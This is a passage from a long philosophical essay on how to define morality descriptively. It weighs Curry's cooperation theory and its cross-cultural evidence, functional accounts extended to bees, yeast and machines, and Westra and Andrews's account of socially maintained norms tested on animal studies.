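Curry treats bravery and deference as forms of cooperation. When two stags compare roars and the weaker one walks away, both avoid the injuries of a fight. Curry thinks human displays of courage and humility also began as ways of settling conflicts with less harm.

Curry's theory predicts that every society that faces these problems will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good, except when one kind of cooperation gets in the way of a larger one. Thieves who loyally help each other rob a bank are cooperating, but in a way that harms everyone else. An employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime fails to show deference but serves a wider group.

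Haidt also defines morality by cooperation, but he divides it into different parts. His moral foundations theory originally listed care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Curry sees no distinct problem of cooperation behind purity, and predicts that people will moralise disgust only when it bears on some other problem of cooperation. They would moralise leaving a corpse where it could infect the neighbours, but not refusing rotten food. So people who agree on the function of morality can still disagree about which of a society's concerns are moral.

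### Evidence from 60 societies, and from 256

To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They took 60 societies that archivists had sampled at random within the world's main regions. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of cultural data in the archive, and at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs that indexers had filed under ethics or norms, or that a further search turned up. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether any of the seven kinds of behaviour appeared as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements by discussion.

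They had 962 observations, and in 961 of them the cooperative behaviour was considered morally good. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, where stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk supported respect for property. The average society had 4.4 of the seven values, and the researchers found no significant differences between regions in how often the values appeared.

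The score of 961 out of 962 is less impressive than it looks, because the coding rules made approval easy to find. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as evidence that people thought it good. The codebook's examples of helping family included avenging a relative's death, so the Kwakiutl chief's raid on sleeping strangers that Benedict described could have counted as evidence that people valued helping family. Its rule against theft applied to theft "from your group at least", so a people who admired raids on their neighbours would not have been a counterexample. The coders also did not record indifference. Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed any explicit case and found none, but ethnographers seldom write down that people don't care about something.

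The result still counts against the philosopher John Locke's claim that nearly every rule of virtue is somewhere "slighted and condemned" by whole societies. The coders looked for societies that condemned helping kin or returning favours and found none.

The figure for fairness is low mostly because the coders used a strict definition, counting only the division of a resource that people might otherwise fight over. The third coder had at first included sharing in general, and the initial agreement between coders on fairness was only 0.14, compared with 0.75 for property, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The nine societies are therefore little evidence against Baumard and colleagues, whose idea of fairness also covers property, mutual help and punishment.

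The amount of writing about a society also affected its score. The coders found more of the seven values for societies with more paragraphs in the archive, with a correlation of 0.43. They found only one value each for the Somali and the Khasi, which almost certainly reflects what ethnographers wrote down and not how these peoples live.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a word-counting program to extend the survey to the archive's other 196 societies, for a total of 256. They drew up lists of words for upholding or violating each of the seven values, starting with 371 terms for virtues and 148 for vices. They expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words, and then removed terms that did not fit. They left out "own", for example, because it occurs in "her own family" as well as in talk of property. Most of the seven values again appeared in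 most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people obtained their food. They considered the method validated because its counts agreed well enough with the earlier hand coding.

This is useful evidence of how widely the seven subjects come up, but weaker evidence of what people approve of, because a word count treats a sentence that praises a thief much like one that condemns him. Another limitation is that the authors and five colleagues who already knew Curry's theory compiled the first lists.

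No method of reading can overcome the limits of ethnographic texts, which rarely show how strongly people hold a value or how many disagree with it. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods, lists further problems with databases of coded ethnographies, including non-random gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. The texts also don't always show what kind of approval they record. A coder would have seen that Ladd's Navajo informants praised helping one's neighbours, but not that their reasons were largely prudential.

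Even if the texts were perfect, showing that people moralise cooperation would test only half of the definition, as the psychologist Paul Bloom observed in a comment printed with the 60-society study. Morality might also include much else. A search for the rest should not begin with Curry's seven headings. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead starts from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment and looks for whatever categories emerge.

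### Morals that do not help

Some moral rules seem to do nothing for cooperation, or even to damage it. Commenting on Curry and colleagues, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the Indian ban on killing cows, which they say has led to overgrazing and hunger. They also cite the ban on selling one's kidney, which prevents exchanges that would leave both parties better off. Bloom adds the example of a man who is condemned for having sex with a pig, since people are not angry with him for being a bad cooperator.

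Curry and colleagues reply that such rules may serve cooperation in less obvious ways. Hindus speak of the cow as a mother, and the ban may also mark membership of a group. (The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in the 1960s that the ban also makes economic sense, because farmers need cows to breed the oxen that pull their ploughs.) Curry and colleagues also suggest cooperative explanations for much of sexual morality. Adultery breaks an exchange of promises, for instance, and eloping defies the elders who arrange marriages. They suggest that bestiality is shameful because it implies that a man cannot attract a mate.

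Fitouchi, who works with Baumard and André, has a more unified explanation for the condemnation of harmless pleasures such as gluttony and drugs. People may believe that indulgence weakens self-control, and that someone without self-control is an unreliable partner. This can be tested, because people who condemn a pleasure should also expect those who enjoy it to cheat more. The explanation for the condemnation of bestiality is much less convincing. With seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, a determined theorist could find a cooperative purpose for nearly any rule, which would make the theory very hard to refute.

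Another reply is that a thing can have a function without performing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many hearts fail to pump properly and are still hearts. A morality that sets neighbours against each other could likewise be a failing morality. But we recognise a failing heart by its anatomy and origin, and we need some equivalent way to recognise a failing morality. If we recognise it because people feel guilty about breaking its rules, or condemn those who do, then guilt and condemnation identify it as a morality, and the function only explains why such things exist. The encyclopedia also suggests that some of these definitions may describe what the theorist thinks morality *should* do, which would accidentally bring back the normative sense.

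The philosopher David Wong thinks morality has a second function, which is to order a person's own motives through ideals of character and of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for instance, admire a gracefully performed ritual for more than its social benefits. Curry and colleagues answer that people have many goals, but only the cooperative ones are moral. On that view, the women Saba Mahmood studied in Cairo were engaged in a moral project only insofar as their piety helped people cooperate. An anthropologist would have good reason to reject this, since the women would not have described their project that way.

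### Law and the rules of the road

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Curry's view can separate morality from law, or from other systems that reduce conflict by solving coordination problems. Many laws help people cooperate without being moral rules. In September 1967, for example, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Either rule lets drivers cooperate by keeping them out of each other's way, but nobody would say that the switch changed the Swedes' morality.

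One answer is that the same moral rule applied before and after the switch, which is that drivers should keep to whatever convention others rely on. This fits Curry's theory, since the codebook lists adopting local conventions as a way of helping one's group. But the codebook also lists correct forms of address and etiquette as ways of showing respect. The dining club's rule about waiting for everyone's plate would then be part of its morality, and the definition would fail Dahl's requirement that it be distinctive. A functionalist could accept this and say that law, manners and morals are parts of one large system for living together. That system is reasonable to study, but it is close to what Edel called social control.

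Bloom asks why, if cooperation is good for us, we regard it as a duty instead of simply liking it, as we like ice cream. Curry and colleagues reply that moral demands seem to come from outside us because they do. Other people make these demands, they argue, and whether an act helps a group cooperate doesn't depend on any one person's preferences. This may well explain the sense of duty, but if that sense is what separates a moral rule from a traffic rule, a definition of morality has to mention it as well as morality's function in cooperation.

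### Bees and yeast

If morality were simply whatever makes cooperation work, beehives and yeast cultures would both have a morality. Worker honeybees sometimes lay eggs, and other workers eat those eggs, which suppresses selfish behaviour and helps keep the hive together. Some yeast cells cooperate by excreting an enzyme that digests sugar outside the cell. Making the enzyme uses up resources, and the digested sugar also feeds nearby cells, including some that make no enzyme. R. Craig MacLean and colleagues found in 2010 that a mixture of the two kinds can grow better than a population made up entirely of producers.

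The published definitions mostly avoid this result, though not always for a good reason. Greene's refers to psychological adaptations, which yeast lacks. Curry's refers to "human social life", which excludes bees only by limiting morality to humans, so it cannot be used to determine whether another species has a morality. Haidt's requires values, virtues and norms as well as the function. That is a better way to exclude yeast, but "virtue" and "norm" then need definitions of their own.

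The economist Herbert Gintis, in another comment on the 60-society study, proposes a more informative difference. Humans make up the rules of their social life and change them to suit their purposes, whereas he thinks other animals' social rules are encoded in their genes. Gintis probably overgeneralizes about animals that learn from one another. But his test excludes bees and yeast because their rules are genetic, and any species that learned its rules and could change them would pass.

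It is better to conclude from the yeast case that serving cooperation may be necessary for a morality but is not sufficient. Someone could still say that yeast has a very simple morality, but yeast holds no values and has no code, so in the ordinary descriptive sense this would add nothing to saying that it excretes an enzyme. Bloom reaches much the same view about rats and dogs, which cooperate and respond to how others cooperate but presumably have no notion of right.

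### What the agents are made of

Functional definitions have a clear advantage for studying unfamiliar minds because they identify morality by what it does, whatever mechanism produces it. Alfano and colleagues compare morality to eating utensils. Chopsticks and forks have the same role, and innate feelings, inherited customs and deliberately built institutions can likewise all carry out the function of morality. Their theory concerns human cooperation, but the argument doesn't require the cooperating agents to be human.

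The mathematical conditions for cooperation also don't depend on what the agents are made of. The condition *q* > *c*/*b* involves only costs, benefits and the chance of knowing a reputation, not nerves or genes. In simulations by Debove and colleagues, the agents were computer programs, and proportional sharing still evolved among them. Hamilton's rule is more restrictive because it requires agents to inherit something, but an inherited program could take the place of a gene.

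Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, applies this reasoning to robots. He argues that moral behaviour is concerned only with the well-being of a society, whatever its members are, and so sees no reason to restrict morality to human or even biological beings. He would ask whether an act fits the group's norms before asking whether the agent is a moral one. But he also says that moral action presupposes agents with needs, and this condition is harder to apply to machines than he suggests. For an organism, benefit and harm ultimately depend on survival and offspring, but the programs in a simulation have payoffs only because a researcher decided which numbers would count as success. If nothing is good or bad for an agent, it is unclear whether it can cooperate or only behave as if it did.

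A machine's history may matter as well. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping blood is still the failing heart's function. A rule among machines might exist because it helped them work together, because an engineer wanted it for some other purpose, or by chance. If function depends on origin, the same rule could have a cooperative function in one group of machines and not in another. If function depends only on present effects, the rule's origin doesn't matter, but then the failing heart is no longer a good reply to the objection about harmful moralities.

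The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives the broadest functional account. She defines ethics as the entire set of behaviours that maintains a society, including those that define it. Some of these behaviours, such as refraining from murder and theft, keep the society going internally. Others give it an identity and set it apart from its neighbours. Her definition accounts for food taboos more easily than Curry's theory does, because a taboo can maintain a society just by marking who belongs to it.

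Bryson's definition is also much broader than the ordinary idea of ethics. She recognises this, and offers it only for the purposes of her argument. Taken literally, it would include growing food and repairing drains. It also fits self-destructive codes poorly. Bryson says that the Nazis had an elaborate system of ethics, which briefly expanded their power and then provoked its own destruction. That agrees with Koonz, but a code that led to the ruin of its society is a strange example of behaviour that maintains a society.

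Bryson concludes that no scientific discovery could settle the place of artificial systems in our ethics. Societies design both their machines and their rules, so they have to choose that place themselves. She thinks people could build machines that are moral agents or moral patients, but recommends against it. That recommendation is normative, and a person could reject it while accepting her definition of ethics.

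### The colony again

Under the broader functional definitions, the unknown colony would probably count as having at least part of a morality, because calling gives the other members food and driving off silent eaters stops them from living on what others find. The observers could test whether the practice has these effects by removing the members that do most of the driving off, then seeing whether silent eating spreads and the colony as a whole gets less to eat.

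Under Alexander's definition, the observers would also have to find out whether a member that ate without calling in one place is treated worse elsewhere by others that were not there. If a caller loses 2 units of benefit by calling and gains 10 when others call in return, reputation alone can sustain the practice only if members know one another's records more than a fifth of the time. For Baumard and colleagues, the observers should also check whether members can leave for other partners and whether those that find more food get to keep more of it.

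None of these tests would distinguish the colony from the dining club, whose custom of waiting also prevents quarrels over food. They also would not show whether the callers value anything, since the colony could pass all of them even if its members called as automatically as yeast cells excrete enzymes.

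## Morality defined as behaviour a community keeps up

Members of the unknown colony drive off those that eat without calling, whereas yeast cells do nothing to a neighbour that fails to make the enzyme. Some philosophers and biologists think a definition of norms should start from this difference. They define a norm by the observable things a community's members do to keep a behaviour going, and leave the psychology behind it for later research.

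Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, made the proposal, and Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *In search of animal normativity*, turned it into a programme for studying monkeys and apes. They set out to define social norms rather than morality. Social norms are rules, often unwritten, about what counts as appropriate behaviour in a community. A community's moral rules are presumably among them, so a way of finding norms in creatures that cannot talk would at least narrow the search for moral rules.

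### Why start with behaviour

Most theories of norms use a mental capacity to explain why people queue or keep promises. Westra and Andrews call this capacity "ought-thought", which is roughly the ability to think about what should happen as well as what does. The theories differ on what this ability consists of. Some require a person to have a rule in mind. Others require beliefs about what other people think one ought to do, a distinctive discomfort when a norm is broken, or a sense of what "we" are doing together.

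Suppose a dominant chimpanzee stops a fight between two others, and a researcher wonders whether the chimpanzee is enforcing a norm. A theorist who thinks norms require rules will want experiments that exclude every explanation that doesn't involve a rule. Those experiments won't interest a theorist who thinks norms depend on feeling and need no rules, and they won't satisfy one who thinks norms require both rules and a shared "we". No study could settle the question for all three, so Westra and Andrews recommend first finding the pattern of behaviour in the group and then investigating what produces it.

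Defining norms as the patterns of behaviour produced by thoughts about what people ought to do also rules out, in advance, the discovery that something simpler produces some of them. Westra and Andrews give the example of a person who stands still on an escalator where everyone else walks. People jostle her as they pass, she finds this unpleasant, and she learns to walk. She need not believe anything about what the others think she ought to do. Westra and Andrews suspect that many human norms rest on simple learning of this kind, and that different people often follow the same norm for different reasons.

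The proposal has a precedent in research on animal culture. In a well-known case, a juvenile Japanese macaque washed potatoes before eating them, and others in the troop took up the practice. In the 1990s, several psychologists denied that this was culture because they thought culture required teaching, imitation or an understanding of other minds. Researchers got past the dispute by separating three meanings of the word. In the broadest sense, culture is any behaviour that animals learn from one another. In a narrower sense, it is a lasting tradition that is typical of one group and that genes and surroundings do not explain. In the narrowest sense, it is cumulative, meaning that each generation modifies what it learns, often until the behaviour is too complex for one individual to reinvent. Biologists have since found culture in at least the broadest sense in species as different as chimpanzees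 and fruit flies.

This precedent supports the method more than any conclusion about norms. Researchers still dispute whether any animal has cumulative culture, and the sceptics of the 1990s could say that this is close to what they had meant by culture, so the original question remains in a narrower form. But researchers can now investigate it in hundreds of known traditions, which they could not do while they were arguing about whether those traditions counted as culture. A broad definition of norms might be similarly useful, even if it leaves the question of morality open.

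### Pattern, maintenance and community

Westra and Andrews define a *normative regularity* as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community".

"Conformity" here means only that members behave in regular, predictable ways, not that they want to fit in. A pattern may assign different behaviour to males and females or to high and low ranks, and it may consist of not doing something, as with a food taboo. Prohibitions are harder to observe than actions, but comparing communities can reveal them. If many people write with their left hands in one community and hardly anyone does in a similar one, the second community may well prohibit it, even if no researcher has seen a child punished for it.

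Members do have to follow the pattern, however, so a rule that everyone teaches and hardly anyone keeps is not a normative regularity. Westra and Andrews exclude such rules deliberately, and remark that people associate unachieved ideals more with ethics than with social norms. If used to define morality, their definition would therefore not cover some values that an ethnographer would record, such as forgiveness in a group that sincerely preaches it but seldom forgives.

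*Social maintenance* is anything members do in response to conformity or nonconformity that gives others an incentive to conform. Members can respond negatively, by attacking an offender, gossiping about him or refusing to work with him, or positively, by including those who conform, raising their status or teaching them. They need not intend any of this as enforcement. If they keep their distance from someone merely because his strange behaviour startles them, he is still worse off for it. Westra and colleagues count retaliation by the victim as well as *third-party punishment*, a penalty imposed by someone the offence did not harm, which is what many researchers look for.

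A pattern of behaviour is socially maintained only if members' responses to breaches explain why individuals conform. An observer therefore has to establish both that members respond to breaches and that their responses affect conformity. If a teacher frowns at every pupil who yawns, but the pupils yawn less only because the room has become cooler, her frowns are not maintaining the change. Researchers studying animals have often established neither point.

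Westra and Andrews leave open what counts as a community. It can be a whole population, a family or a pair of friends, and one individual can belong to several communities with conflicting norms. Emigrants may keep following the norms of the country they left because they still care what people there think. A researcher could abuse this flexibility by counting only those who conform as members, and so find perfect conformity anywhere. Westra and Andrews therefore want researchers to justify their choice of community independently of the norm they hope to find. With monkeys, this might mean recording which ones travel together before looking at what they eat.

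### Hart and Bicchieri on what the definition leaves out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that rules could not be described fully from the outside. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he contrasts a group that regularly goes to the cinema with one in which men take off their hats in church. Nobody criticises a person who stays at home on cinema night, but people criticise a man who keeps his hat on in church and regard what he did as a good reason to.

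Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes, *Norms-like Patterns*, quote Hart's account of this difference. A social rule has an "internal aspect", a "critical reflective attitude" towards a pattern of behaviour as a common standard. People show this attitude when they criticise others and themselves, demand conformity and use words like "ought". Self-criticism is especially important. An outsider can learn to predict that a man in a hat will get angry looks, much as he predicts rain from clouds, but a member who accepts the rule also thinks he would deserve those looks if he wore one.

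A gang might demand money each week from every shopkeeper on a street and beat up anyone who doesn't pay. If the gang belongs to the community, paying is a normative regularity, because members' responses explain why the shopkeepers pay. Hart would say that the shopkeepers aren't following a rule, because they feel forced to pay and wouldn't blame one another for getting away with not paying. Most people would agree with Hart that this differs from a norm of paying one's debts, and the difference seems to matter a great deal for morality.

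Hart's evidence for the internal aspect is mostly verbal, so a creature without language could hardly show that it had one. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) summarises a theory by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes that helps show where Hart and Westra disagree. Heyes divides norms into compliance, enforcement and commentary. People comply to win approval, enforce by reacting well or badly to what others do, and comment by judging in words what is appropriate. Compliance and enforcement are enough for a normative regularity, but Hart's internal aspect appears mainly in commentary. A creature without language might still have some wordless version of it, such as a readiness to accept a penalty without fighting back, but fear would produce the same behaviour.

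The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by people's expectations of one another. According to *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024), she counts a behavioural rule as a social norm when individuals prefer to follow it provided they believe that most people in their reference network follow it and that most of those people think one ought to follow it. A person's reference network is the people they care about when making such decisions. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

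The word "provided" is essential because it makes following a social norm conditional on what others do and think. Suppose a walker carries her litter home because she thinks other walkers do so and would disapprove if she did not. She is following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because she would start dropping litter if she found out she was wrong on either point. Another walker would carry his litter home whatever anyone else did or thought. Bicchieri regards commitments like his, which do not depend on what others do, as closer to moral norms. A normative regularity would include both walkers as long as other people's reactions sustained the general pattern.

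Bicchieri's account is more useful for changing human practices. A village may keep up child marriage even though most parents privately dislike it, because each thinks the others insist on it. An observer who recorded only behaviour and sanctions would miss this mistake, and correcting it might end the practice. But Bicchieri's conditions require beliefs about other people's beliefs. According to Andrews and colleagues, most developmental psychologists think children cannot form such beliefs until about four and a half. Yet younger children already correct people who play a game the wrong way. It seems better to say that these children take part in norms without meeting Bicchieri's conditions than to deny that they have norms.

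*Norms-like Patterns* objects that a normative regularity gives members no reason to conform apart from the rewards and penalties. The definition indeed specifies no other reason, though members may have further reasons of their own. Westra and Andrews accept this limitation so that researchers can find out which reasons, if any, a given creature has. But a definition of morality cannot leave those reasons open if part of holding a moral value is regarding some conduct as called for even when it brings no benefit.

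### Ruling out other regularities

A group may behave in a regular way for many reasons unrelated to norms. A researcher who finds a pattern has to consider at least the shared environment, instinct, individual habit and copying.

Savannah animals gather at the same watering hole in the dry season because there is no other water. Researchers can rule out this kind of explanation by comparing groups that live in similar surroundings. In the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, for example, some chimpanzee communities prefer stone tools and others prefer wooden ones for the same foraging task. If both materials are available to all the communities, their surroundings do not explain the difference.

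A pattern of behaviour can have an environmental cause and still be socially maintained. Westra and Andrews describe a ski hill where the rules forbid skiing out of bounds. Most skiers stay on the marked runs because the snow there is smooth and the runs lead to the lift and the car park. The ski patrol also scolds skiers who leave the runs. Both the terrain and the scolding help keep skiers in bounds. To find out how much the scolding contributes, one would have to see how many people went out of bounds when the patrol was away.

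Researchers also need to check whether instinct alone explains a behaviour. They can look for differences between groups of one species, or move young animals into a different society. *Group-level signatures in bonobo sociality* describes an experiment in which juvenile rhesus macaques lived with stumptail macaques and became more likely to reconcile after fights, so their species evidently does not fix how often they reconcile. Westra and colleagues do not exclude every pattern with a biological basis, however. Humans probably inherit an aversion to incest, but they also condemn and punish it. Researchers have to rule out that individuals would behave the same way however others reacted.

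Most people open doors with their right hands out of individual habit. They are right-handed, they would do the same if they lived alone, and nobody objects when someone uses the left. Animals that change groups are a good test of whether a behaviour is purely individual habit, because they would keep such a habit after the move. Female chimpanzees in the Taï Forest that move to a new community adopt its tools, even when those tools are less efficient than the ones they used before.

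Copying is much harder to exclude. Psychologists distinguish *informational* conformity, doing as others do because they probably know something useful, from *normative* conformity, doing so because of how they will react. A chimpanzee that takes up the local tools might be doing either. Comparing communities and following immigrants cannot separate the two, since both make newcomers behave like residents. Researchers have to find out what happens to an animal that deviates, and whether animals conform less when nobody is watching. Most of the field methods that Westra and colleagues propose are ways to find this out.

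One group of methods looks at bystanders. Chimpanzees grunt in a particular way to tell companions about food, but they sometimes stay silent when another chimpanzee approaches. Observers could record whether others later treat the silent ones worse, for example by not responding when they call. They could also check whether adults tolerate a breach by an infant more readily than the same breach by an adult, which would suggest that they expect adults to know better. Signs of teaching would also count as evidence, such as an adult letting a youngster practise on her.

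Researchers can also study the animal that conforms. Lydia Hopper and colleagues (2011) taught the top-ranking female in each of two chimpanzee groups to exchange one of two kinds of token for food. In one group, her token earned a piece of carrot, while the other kind earned a grape, which chimpanzees prefer. Most of her companions discovered that the other token earned a grape, but they kept choosing the carrot token as she did. Westra and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment and letting the chimpanzees choose in private. If they chose grapes when alone and carrots in company, their conformity would depend on the others' presence.

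Even that result would leave some doubt. A subordinate might avoid the grape in company because a dominant animal would snatch it, which would be ordinary competition for food. The evidence would be much stronger if animals that openly chose the grape and ate it also lost grooming partners afterwards.

A change in an animal's pupil size or nose temperature can show that it has noticed something unexpected, but surprise does not help maintain a community's behaviour unless it affects others. These measurements are useful when combined with observations of behaviour. If animals of every rank notice a breach but only the high-ranking ones act on it, the others probably hold back because they lack the power to intervene.

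If everyone obeys a norm, observers will never see anyone enforce it. Westra and Andrews deal with this by defining maintenance as what members *would* do if someone broke the norm. Researchers may then have to arrange a breach to see how members respond. Seeing no penalties in a well-behaved group is therefore weak evidence that it has no norms.

### Persistence with and without maintenance

Persistence means that a pattern survives changes in members, situations or incentives, and it differs from maintenance. Animals may visit the same watering hole for centuries without any social pressure, and a school class may enforce a fashion fiercely for a month and then forget it. Southern resident killer whales, off the Pacific coast of North America, still specialise in chinook salmon although chinook stocks are declining and other prey is available. Their preference has persisted through a large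 change in incentives, but nobody has shown that the whales do anything to one another to maintain it.

Persistence matters for morality because we would hesitate to say a group holds a value if that value disappeared as soon as one member left or one reward stopped. Westra and Andrews distinguish norms that last only while members enforce them from norms that continue after enforcement ends. A pedestrian who waits for the signal on an empty road at night is following the second kind. Westra and Andrews also suggest that a norm will last better if people have several motives for following it. If some people fear gossip, others like to belong and others act from habit, the norm may survive even if the gossip stops.

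In an experiment reported in 2013, Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten gave groups of wild vervet monkeys pink and blue corn, and at first made one colour taste unpleasant. The unpleasant colour differed between groups. Later both colours tasted fine, but the monkeys still preferred the colour that had always tasted fine, and infants born into the group acquired the same preference. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference tended to switch.

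The preference lasted after new members arrived and the bad taste that had caused it was gone. Monkeys gave it up when they left, so it belonged more to the group than to the individual. But the experiment shows only that the preference was passed on. The researchers did not report that a monkey suffered for eating the wrong colour or benefited from eating the right one. Infants could have learned from what the adults around them ate, and it is sensible for a newcomer to assume that the residents know which food is safe. Westra and colleagues propose repeating the experiment while recording how quickly each immigrant forms relationships, to see whether those that switch sooner do better.

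A study of zoo chimpanzees provides some evidence of this kind, though very little. The females of one group had a custom of walking with their arms crossed, which makes walking less efficient. Zoe Goldsborough and colleagues (2021) reported that when two new females joined, one soon adopted the walk and the other did not. Two years later, the one that had adopted it seemed better integrated into the group.

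If the residents accepted her because of the walk, they were maintaining the custom by rewarding it. But a sociable chimpanzee might spend more time near the others, and so pick up their walk and make friends more easily, without either causing the other. With only two animals, chance is also a good explanation. Westra and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal and say that, to improve it, researchers would have to show that residents became friendlier after a newcomer began to cross her arms, and then allow for other things that win friends, such as how much grooming she did. The case shows that the custom was transmitted to one chimpanzee, but it is only weak evidence that the residents maintained it.

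*A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes an impressive case of persistence in a troop of savanna baboons in Kenya. In the mid-1980s, tuberculosis killed half of the troop's males. The more aggressive males died, and the survivors were unusually peaceful. They spent a lot of time grooming and associating with females, and low-ranking males showed signs of less stress than usual. Ten years later, the troop was still like this, although none of those males remained. Male baboons leave the troop of their birth at adolescence, so the new males had grown up elsewhere and adopted the troop's ways after joining.

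This pattern therefore continued after every male that had started it had been replaced. Sapolsky and Share tested several explanations, mainly by looking at how resident females treated the new males. Andrews and colleagues list the case in a table as a "socially maintained" culture, but that description goes further than the evidence. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary published with the study, describes it as unclear how the culture passed to the new males. It suggests that females may have steered them by responding well to certain behaviour, and adds that a single study without experiments can hardly settle the question.

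If the females groomed gentle newcomers and avoided rough ones, they gave the males an incentive to be gentle, and the culture was a normative regularity. If they were friendly to every newcomer from the start, the males may have become calmer because the troop around them was calm. The females would still have helped to cause the pattern, but not by responding to conformity. Until someone shows that they treated gentle and rough males differently, the case is strong evidence of transmission, but maintenance is only a plausible guess.

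Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) studied persistence in a laboratory, where they could control how a pattern began. They used a visual illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room appears to move. People judging on their own usually estimate that it moves about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell placed newcomers in small groups with confederates, who had secretly agreed to give estimates of about fifteen or sixteen inches, and the newcomers' estimates rose. The experimenters then replaced one member at a time with a new participant, first the confederates and then the genuine participants. High estimates outlasted the confederates by about four or five generations before the groups drifted back to the estimates people give on their own.

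A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the planted estimate is 16 inches, people judging alone would say 4, and each generation keeps 70% of the previous generation's excess. The excess falls from 12 inches to about 2 over five generations, so the fifth generation says about 6 inches. If members had laughed at low estimates and this had raised the proportion kept to 98%, the fifth generation would still say nearly 15. These percentages are invented, but they show why even mild enforcement can make an arbitrary practice last much longer.

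The experimenters arranged no penalty for low estimates and no reward for high ones, though some participants may have worried about seeming odd. Participants heard one another's estimates, and in a dark room it was reasonable to treat these as information. The experiment therefore shows a tradition being passed on for a while and then failing, but it does not show the group maintaining it. Some arbitrary traditions may still last without enforcement. The participants could look at the light and form their own impression each time, whereas a vervet that never tastes the other corn gets no such correction.

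### Crickets that march or die

Westra and Andrews discuss an objection based on Mormon crickets. When these crickets run short of protein and salt, they march in large bands, and their main remaining source of both is other crickets. Each cricket chases the one in front and flees from the one behind, and those that stop get eaten. The crickets behave alike, other members make it dangerous to do otherwise, and this danger explains why they march. Marching therefore qualifies as a normative regularity, though hardly anyone would say that crickets have a norm of marching.

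Antelopes that stray from the herd also get eaten, but by lions, which do not belong to the herd. The crickets qualify only because their predators are members of their own group, which makes the result look like an accident of the definition.

Westra and Andrews accept the result. They think the objection appeals to ordinary intuitions about norms, which include the assumptions about ought-thought that they want to set aside. Some human norms, such as walking on an escalator to avoid being jostled, may work in much the same way. Andrews and colleagues add that they made the definition permissive on purpose, because starting with a narrow one might cause researchers to miss some of the mechanisms that sustain norms in humans. Researchers can draw finer distinctions later.

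This is reasonable as advice about research, and calling the pattern a "normative regularity" instead of a "norm" avoids much of the oddity. But the crickets reveal a gap, because nothing in a cricket's behaviour is directed at keeping up the march. It bites the one in front because it is hungry, and it would just as readily bite one that was marching too slowly to escape.

*Norms-like Patterns* proposes a condition that would exclude the crickets without requiring thought about rules. A "norm-like pattern" exists because individuals reward, punish or signal compliance, and at least some of these acts have the collective goal of upholding the pattern. Acts can have a collective goal that no individual has in mind, as long as they are coordinated and coordination of this type normally makes the outcome more likely. The crickets bite to get food, and the march is a by-product. A group of monkeys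 that acted together against anyone who attacked an infant might well meet the condition.

The extra condition may also exclude the escalator norm, since people who push past someone in their way want to get upstairs and are not trying to uphold a norm. Westra and Andrews regard it as a real norm with a very simple basis. Excluding it is less of a problem for a definition of morality, because few people would expect to find it on a list of moral norms.

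### Norms that are not moral

A more serious objection to the definition, when the question is which creatures have a morality, is that it covers norms in general. Andrews and colleagues say it should cover dress, etiquette and morality alike. A man who wears his hat in church and a man who robs the collection box have both broken a pattern that others maintain, and the definition does not distinguish them. Edel's complaint about merging morality with social control applies here almost word for word, because social maintenance is roughly what he meant by social control.

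Westra and Andrews would not be surprised by this objection, since they turned to norms partly because psychologists had failed to agree on what makes a judgement moral. They leave open whether moral thinking is a distinct kind of normative thinking, and say it would not be a problem if the idea of a special moral psychology were largely a product of Western history. On this view, a researcher should ask which norms a community has and how its members keep them up, and may never need to ask which of them are moral. This position is coherent, but it does not answer the question about morality, because it replaces that question with one about norms.

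One could try to narrow the definition so that it covers only morality. Westra and colleagues narrow it for other purposes, distinguishing sets of norms that set one community apart from others of its species, and norms about how to enforce norms. Many Western communities, for instance, allow parents but not strangers to punish a misbehaving child, though a stranger may object if the parents are too harsh. To find norms about enforcement among animals, observers would check whether others treat an enforcer better than a bystander who sees an offence and does nothing.

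None of these distinctions separates morals from manners. Etiquette also has norms about enforcement, since it is rude to point out a guest's rudeness. Etiquette can also outlast enforcement, since people who live alone often go on using a knife and fork. The severity of the penalty doesn't separate the two either, because schoolchildren may shun a classmate for wearing the wrong shoes and do nothing to one who is ungrateful. An observer could count as moral only the patterns that protect others from harm, but that assumes a view of what morality is about, and social maintenance would no longer be what makes a norm moral.

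The cases of the secret promise and Westermarck's lone critic also suggest that an individual can have a morality that no community keeps up, so social maintenance is probably not necessary for every morality. It is more plausible as a requirement for the morality of a *group*. If the members of a group never responded to cruelty in any way, and would not if it happened, it would be strange to say that the group condemned it, even if many of its members privately did.

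### What the observers can now conclude

The unknown colony fits this definition better than the vervets, chimpanzees or baboons do. Newcomers do not call at first, so calling is probably not a habit they bring with them or an instinct that appears without company. A second colony that did not call on the same terrain would help rule out the environment as the cause. Above all, observers have seen members drive off those that eat without calling, the kind of response to nonconformity that nobody recorded in the corn experiment.

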